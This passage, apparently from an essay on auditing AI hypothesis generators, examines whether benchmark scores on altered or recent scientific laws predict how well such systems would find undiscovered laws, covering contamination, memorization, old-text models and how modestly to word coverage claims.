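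But many of the missing formulas restate other formulas. The scoring treats "$x$ and ($x$ or $y$)" as distinct from "$x$", although the two always give the same answer. Chen and colleagues count 40 admissible formulas in one instance with a single observation. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, and the observation fixes the output for one of them, so the 40 formulas can represent at most eight different rules. GPT-4o found nine of the 40 and stopped, claiming to have covered them all. That claim was wrong by the benchmark's count but may have been closer to true for the distinct rules. An auditor who applies these measures to equations should merge formulas that agree for every input before calculating recovery.

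For most scientific questions, nobody can list all the admissible hypotheses. *Before the Action* (2026) presents a benchmark that scores sets of hypotheses for such questions, using a rubric that includes how many distinct directions the hypotheses cover and whether any merely reword others. A high score means that the set is varied, but without a complete list, the auditor can't calculate what share of the important hypotheses it contains.

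## Whether coverage of altered laws predicts coverage of unknown ones

An auditor tests a generator on altered laws to learn how it would do on undiscovered ones. Nobody can check that inference directly, because there is no list of undiscovered laws. The nearest substitute is laws published after a model's training ended. In SciGame, Zhao and colleagues tested nine models on both altered laws and these newer ones, so their results offer a rough check.

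Given four observations, all nine models scored zero on the altered classical laws under the strict rule, so those scores could not predict which models would do better on new laws. Scores on altered versions of the new laws were more useful, correlating at 0.64 with scores on the true versions across the models. But with only nine models, the 95 per cent interval runs from just below zero to 0.92. The true and altered versions also came from the same papers and had the same variables, which probably raised the correlation. For now, the inference from altered laws to unknown ones rests mostly on argument, and there are at least four reasons to doubt it.

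### Close neighbours of known laws

Most altered laws are only a few changes away from a textbook formula, so a generator could find many of them by trying small edits. Newton's law of gravitation has nine parts, by the count used in LLM-SRBench. If a program can swap each part for any of ten others, there are 90 formulas one change away from Newton's, 3,600 two changes away and 84,000 three changes away. A computer could probably fit all of them to a table of data within hours. A generator that searched this way would do well on many altered laws but could not reach a law far from any textbook formula.

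Wiemann and colleagues raise a similar objection to NewtonBench. They describe its laws as familiar ones with shifted parameters, and argue that real breakthroughs often depend on working out which variables matter or noticing a hidden one. The description is a little unfair, since some NewtonBench laws replace a product of masses with a sum. But they are right that the generator doesn't have to find the variables itself.

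Listing a law's inputs in the prompt can help a generator a great deal, as Joseph Black's law for the temperature of mixtures shows. The law depends on each substance's specific heat, the heat needed to warm a given mass of it by one degree. Thermometers don't measure specific heat, so someone had to think of the concept before anyone could state the law. If an auditor altered Black's law, the prompt would probably list specific heat as an input, and the generator would start with arguably the hardest step already done.

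On the other hand, much research needs no new concept. For SciLaws-Bench, Huang and colleagues favoured active research topics where the published formulas leave room for improvement, and in many of these a better formula in the same variables would be a real advance. Altered laws are a reasonable stand-in for discoveries of this kind. Let $w$ be the share of unknown laws that lie close to known ones and use familiar variables. If the generator's coverage is $c_{\text{near}}$ on those laws and $c_{\text{far}}$ on the rest, then

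$$C_{\text{unknown}}=w\,c_{\text{near}}+(1-w)\,c_{\text{far}}$$

Altered equations give an estimate of $c_{\text{near}}$ only, and the value of $w$ is unknown. In an invented example with $c_{\text{near}}=0.40$ and $c_{\text{far}}=0.05$, coverage of unknown laws is 36.5 per cent if $w$ is 0.9 and 12 per cent if $w$ is 0.2.

Simulated worlds give some idea of $c_{\text{far}}$. In DiscoverPhysics, even the strongest models consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure, such as an extra dimension or several particle species that look alike. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that the physics in these worlds is unusual but designed by people, not genuinely novel. The objection therefore holds against any single figure for coverage of unknown laws. An auditor can answer it by reporting results for altered equations and simulated worlds separately.

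### Laws that language models wrote

GPT-4o supplied many of the terms in LSR-Synth, and AI agents proposed the hidden laws in SciLaws-Bench. Language models may readily produce laws of this kind, so a generator built on a language model might find them more easily than laws of nature. There seems to be no published test of this, so the objection is an inference from how researchers built the two benchmarks.

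The effect could be large in principle. Suppose a generator might make any of 510 changes to a known law. It proposes each of ten common changes in 5 per cent of its attempts and each of the 500 rare ones in 0.1 per cent. In ten attempts, it has a 40 per cent chance of proposing any given common change and a 1 per cent chance of proposing any given rare one. If a model with the same tendencies wrote the test, half of the altered laws would use a common change, and coverage would be about 21 per cent. If the unknown laws used all 510 changes equally often, coverage would be less than 2 per cent. The example exaggerates the problem because this generator ignores the data. One that used the data well would rely less on the common changes.

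The procedure for choosing the hidden laws in SciLaws-Bench may add to the effect. The final judge prefers variants that are simple and plausible, and a sensible generator would try those first. (Nature may have a similar preference, which would make this less of a problem.)

The available results suggest that shared habits don't make these tests easy. Models that had no data found almost none of the LSR-Synth equations, and the fourteen models on SciLaws-Bench recovered the complete altered law in only about one run in eight. Shared habits could still inflate these low scores. To measure the bias, an auditor could prepare three sets of altered laws of similar complexity, one written by a language model, one by scientists and one produced by random edits that keep the units consistent. If the generator did clearly better on the first set, especially when its developer also made the model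 that wrote the laws, the auditor should rely on the other two.

### Knowledge that helps in real research

Testing on altered laws could also underestimate a generator's coverage of unknown laws. Altering a law makes some existing knowledge false, so a generator that uses existing knowledge to guide its search may score lower, even though doing so would help it find real laws.

Shojaee and colleagues designed LLM-SR to exploit such knowledge. They argue that older symbolic regression programs search inefficiently because they cannot use it, and they list the verbal description of the problem among the components LLM-SR needs. Results in the A-SR paper by Zhao and colleagues support this view. The table gives prediction errors as a percentage of the variance in the data, within and outside the range the programs learned from.

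| Program | Language model | Oscillator, outside | Bacteria, within | Bacteria, outside | Aluminium, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uDSR | None | 0.07 | 33 | 546 | 17.6 |
| PySR | None | 31 | 3.8 | 101 | 13.0 |
| LLM-SR | GPT-3.5 | 0.05 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| A-SR | GPT-3.5 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 5.4 |

On the bacteria problem, PySR's formula was nearly as accurate as LLM-SR's within the range of the data. Outside that range, it was about as inaccurate as always predicting the average. Several formulas evidently fitted the data, and knowledge of how bacteria respond to temperature and acidity probably helped the language models find one that also worked outside its range.

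The equation for the bacteria is itself an altered law. Shojaee and colleagues designed the problem so that general knowledge would help but a memorized formula would not. Whether an altered law penalises sound knowledge therefore depends on what the auditor changes.

Enough data should lead a generator to favor an altered law, even one that contradicts something well established. Suppose a generator considers the textbook law a thousand times as likely as the altered one, and each measurement is twice as probable under the altered law. After ten measurements the two laws are about equally likely, and after twenty the altered law is about a thousand times as likely. But this calculation applies only if the generator has thought of the altered law, and strong expectations may keep it from doing so. In SciGame, average scores were twice as high on the true recent laws as on their altered versions,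 although no model could state the true ones exactly without data. Useful background knowledge is one possible reason.

Zhao and colleagues openly defend the use of prior knowledge in A-SR. The system relies on a language model for proposals, and the main question for them is whether feedback from the data can turn those proposals into a reliable search. They concede that rearranged and synthetic equations leave some risk of memorization. One of A-SR's successes shows why. It is the relativistic formula for mass, solved for velocity:

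$$v=-c\sqrt{1-m_0^2/m^2}$$

Few textbooks print this version, but the square root is familiar from any account of relativity.

Because of this risk, Zhao and colleagues supplement exact matches with numerical accuracy, accuracy outside the range of the data, the structure of the formulas and the course of the search. Of these additions, only the course of the search helps much in detecting recall.

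An auditor still has to separate knowledge from inference, because a generator's existing knowledge will help it find some unknown laws and hinder it in finding others. The audit should therefore report coverage separately for true laws that the generator could not recall, where its knowledge mostly helps, and for altered laws, where its knowledge may mislead it. For unknown laws close to existing science, the first figure is probably nearer the top of the plausible range of coverage and the second nearer the bottom.

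### Published tests in later training data

Later models may train on published altered laws, though there seems to be no published case of a model reproducing one it had learned from a benchmark. An auditor could look for one by repeating a NewtonBench check in which three models from 2025 could not produce any of the altered laws without data. If a newer model produced many of them without data, it would probably have learned them from the published list.

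Training on similar laws is harder to detect than training on the test itself. For one version of A-SR, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 3,654 examples that GPT-5.5 had produced while working on synthetic problems. These problems resembled those in LSR-Synth, covering growth, reaction rates, materials and oscillators, but did not include the benchmark's answers. Averaged over the four fields, the system predicted the data to within 1 per cent on 38.3 per cent of LSR-Synth problems, up from 36.3 per cent. Training on similar laws therefore helped only slightly here, though heavier training might help more.

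Wiemann and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, could raise models' scores on DiscoverPhysics, because models were much more likely to pass a world in five attempts than in one. The researchers caution that a higher score after such training would not show that the models had become better at making discoveries in general. An auditor should therefore ask the developer whether the generator has trained on altered laws of any kind, including any the developer created.

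One remedy is to keep some tests private. Wiemann and colleagues withhold 11 of their 22 worlds and omit their names from the figures. If a later model did much better on the public worlds than on the private ones, that would suggest a leak, but 11 worlds of each kind are enough to detect only a large difference. Even if both halves were equally hard and nothing had leaked, a gap at least as wide as 8 passes to 3 would occur about 9 per cent of the time. Using the private tests also risks exposing them, because testing a commercial model usually requires sending the prompts to its developer's servers.

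Fresh laws avoid both problems. The DiscoverPhysics simulator generates data from any force law the auditor specifies, so a new world needs no stored data, though someone still has to write its rubric. Altered equations take less work to create anew for each audit, and the auditor can publish them afterwards so that others can check the result.

### Laws newer than the training text

Laws published after a generator's training are much less artificial than altered laws, because they are true and scientists considered them worth reporting. The collection procedure in SciGame (Zhao et al.) is designed so that anyone can rerun it with later dates when new models appear.

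Their filter depends on the cutoff dates that developers report, so they say it reduces contamination but can't rule it out. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913* that a model's effective cutoff can differ from the reported one. A result may also have circulated in a thesis or a talk before the first preprint. These laws may also be easier to find than laws that will stay unknown for decades, because people have just found them with current methods.

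Obscure laws are easier to collect than recent ones. In *Phy-SRBench*, Makke and Chawla use equations from high-energy physics, which they think are so specialised that language models may not have memorized them. The auditor would still have to run a recall test, since models could reproduce many of the research formulas in SciLaws-Bench.

### Generators trained on old text

Another approach is to train a generator only on text from before a law was discovered. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a language model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Hubble's law, which relates a galaxy's speed to its distance, dates from 1929. For a model like this, it would be a true and important law that nobody had yet written down, the kind a coverage audit ideally needs.

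Keeping knowledge from after the cutoff out of a model is difficult. Luo and colleagues tested their models with questions about historical events. One version of TypewriterLM correctly explained and dated 6.2 per cent of 576 events before the cutoff and 0.1 per cent (about one) of 1,168 later events. When the date did not have to be right, the figures were 20.3 and 0.6 per cent. The low figures for later events are only partly reassuring, because the model also failed to recall most of the earlier events.

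Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to dating errors. Some library records give the year a journal or series began, so later volumes passed the filter. Scientific journals also run for decades, so a volume containing a later law could pass the filter in the same way.

TypewriterLM is also weak. It scored 27.9 per cent on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, which is only slightly better than guessing among four answers. Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 51.6 per cent. If TypewriterLM failed to find Hubble's law, the auditor could not tell whether it could not come up with the right hypothesis or was just bad at working with data.

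A larger model might do better, but the supply of old text is limited, and more text brings more chances of leakage. Luo and colleagues mention a model with 13 billion parameters and a 1930 cutoff that could still name who was US president in 1936. Such a model's results would also be evidence about that model, while the generator under audit would have learned from very different text.

### What the data alone allow

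Symbolic regression programs have no published laws to recall, so they give a baseline for what can be found from the same data without scientific knowledge.

The auditor should run several programs, give them a generous computing budget and count a law as recoverable if any of them finds it, because the best program can depend on the problem. On the oscillator problem, uDSR was far more accurate than PySR outside the range of the data, so an auditor who ran only PySR would have underestimated what could be recovered from the data. On the bacteria problem, PySR did better.

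If the generator finds altered laws that none of the programs can, it contributes either useful knowledge or a better search method, and either could help it find unknown laws. If it finds only the laws that the programs also find, the audit gives no reason to expect more from it than from free software.

### Wording a coverage claim

GPT-6's result on the Moat tasks in SciLaws-Bench shows how much the wording matters. An overstated report might read:

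> GPT-6 can discover 39 per cent of the scientific laws that nobody has found yet.

The same result supports a longer and more modest statement:

GPT-6 found the complete altered law in 18 of 46 tasks, or 39 per cent (95 per cent interval 26 to 54). It had one run per task and submitted one formula at the end. AI agents made each law by changing the structure of a published formula. None of the fourteen models tested, including GPT-6, could reliably state the published formulas behind these 46 tasks without data, although GPT-6 could state 34 per cent of those in the whole benchmark. The prompts named the relevant variables, simulators supplied data with limited noise, and a language model judged the answers.

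The first version presents altered formulas as undiscovered laws, omits the number of attempts, and doesn't show how small the test was. The interval in the second version accounts for the uncertainty in generalizing from only 46 tasks to more tasks of the same kind, but not for the possibility that unknown laws are nothing like the altered ones.

If a client needs a single figure for coverage of unknown laws, the auditor should state the assumptions behind it so that readers who disagree can substitute their own. For example, if half of the unknown laws resembled the altered ones and the generator found none of the others, 39 per cent coverage of altered laws would imply about 20 per cent coverage of unknown ones.
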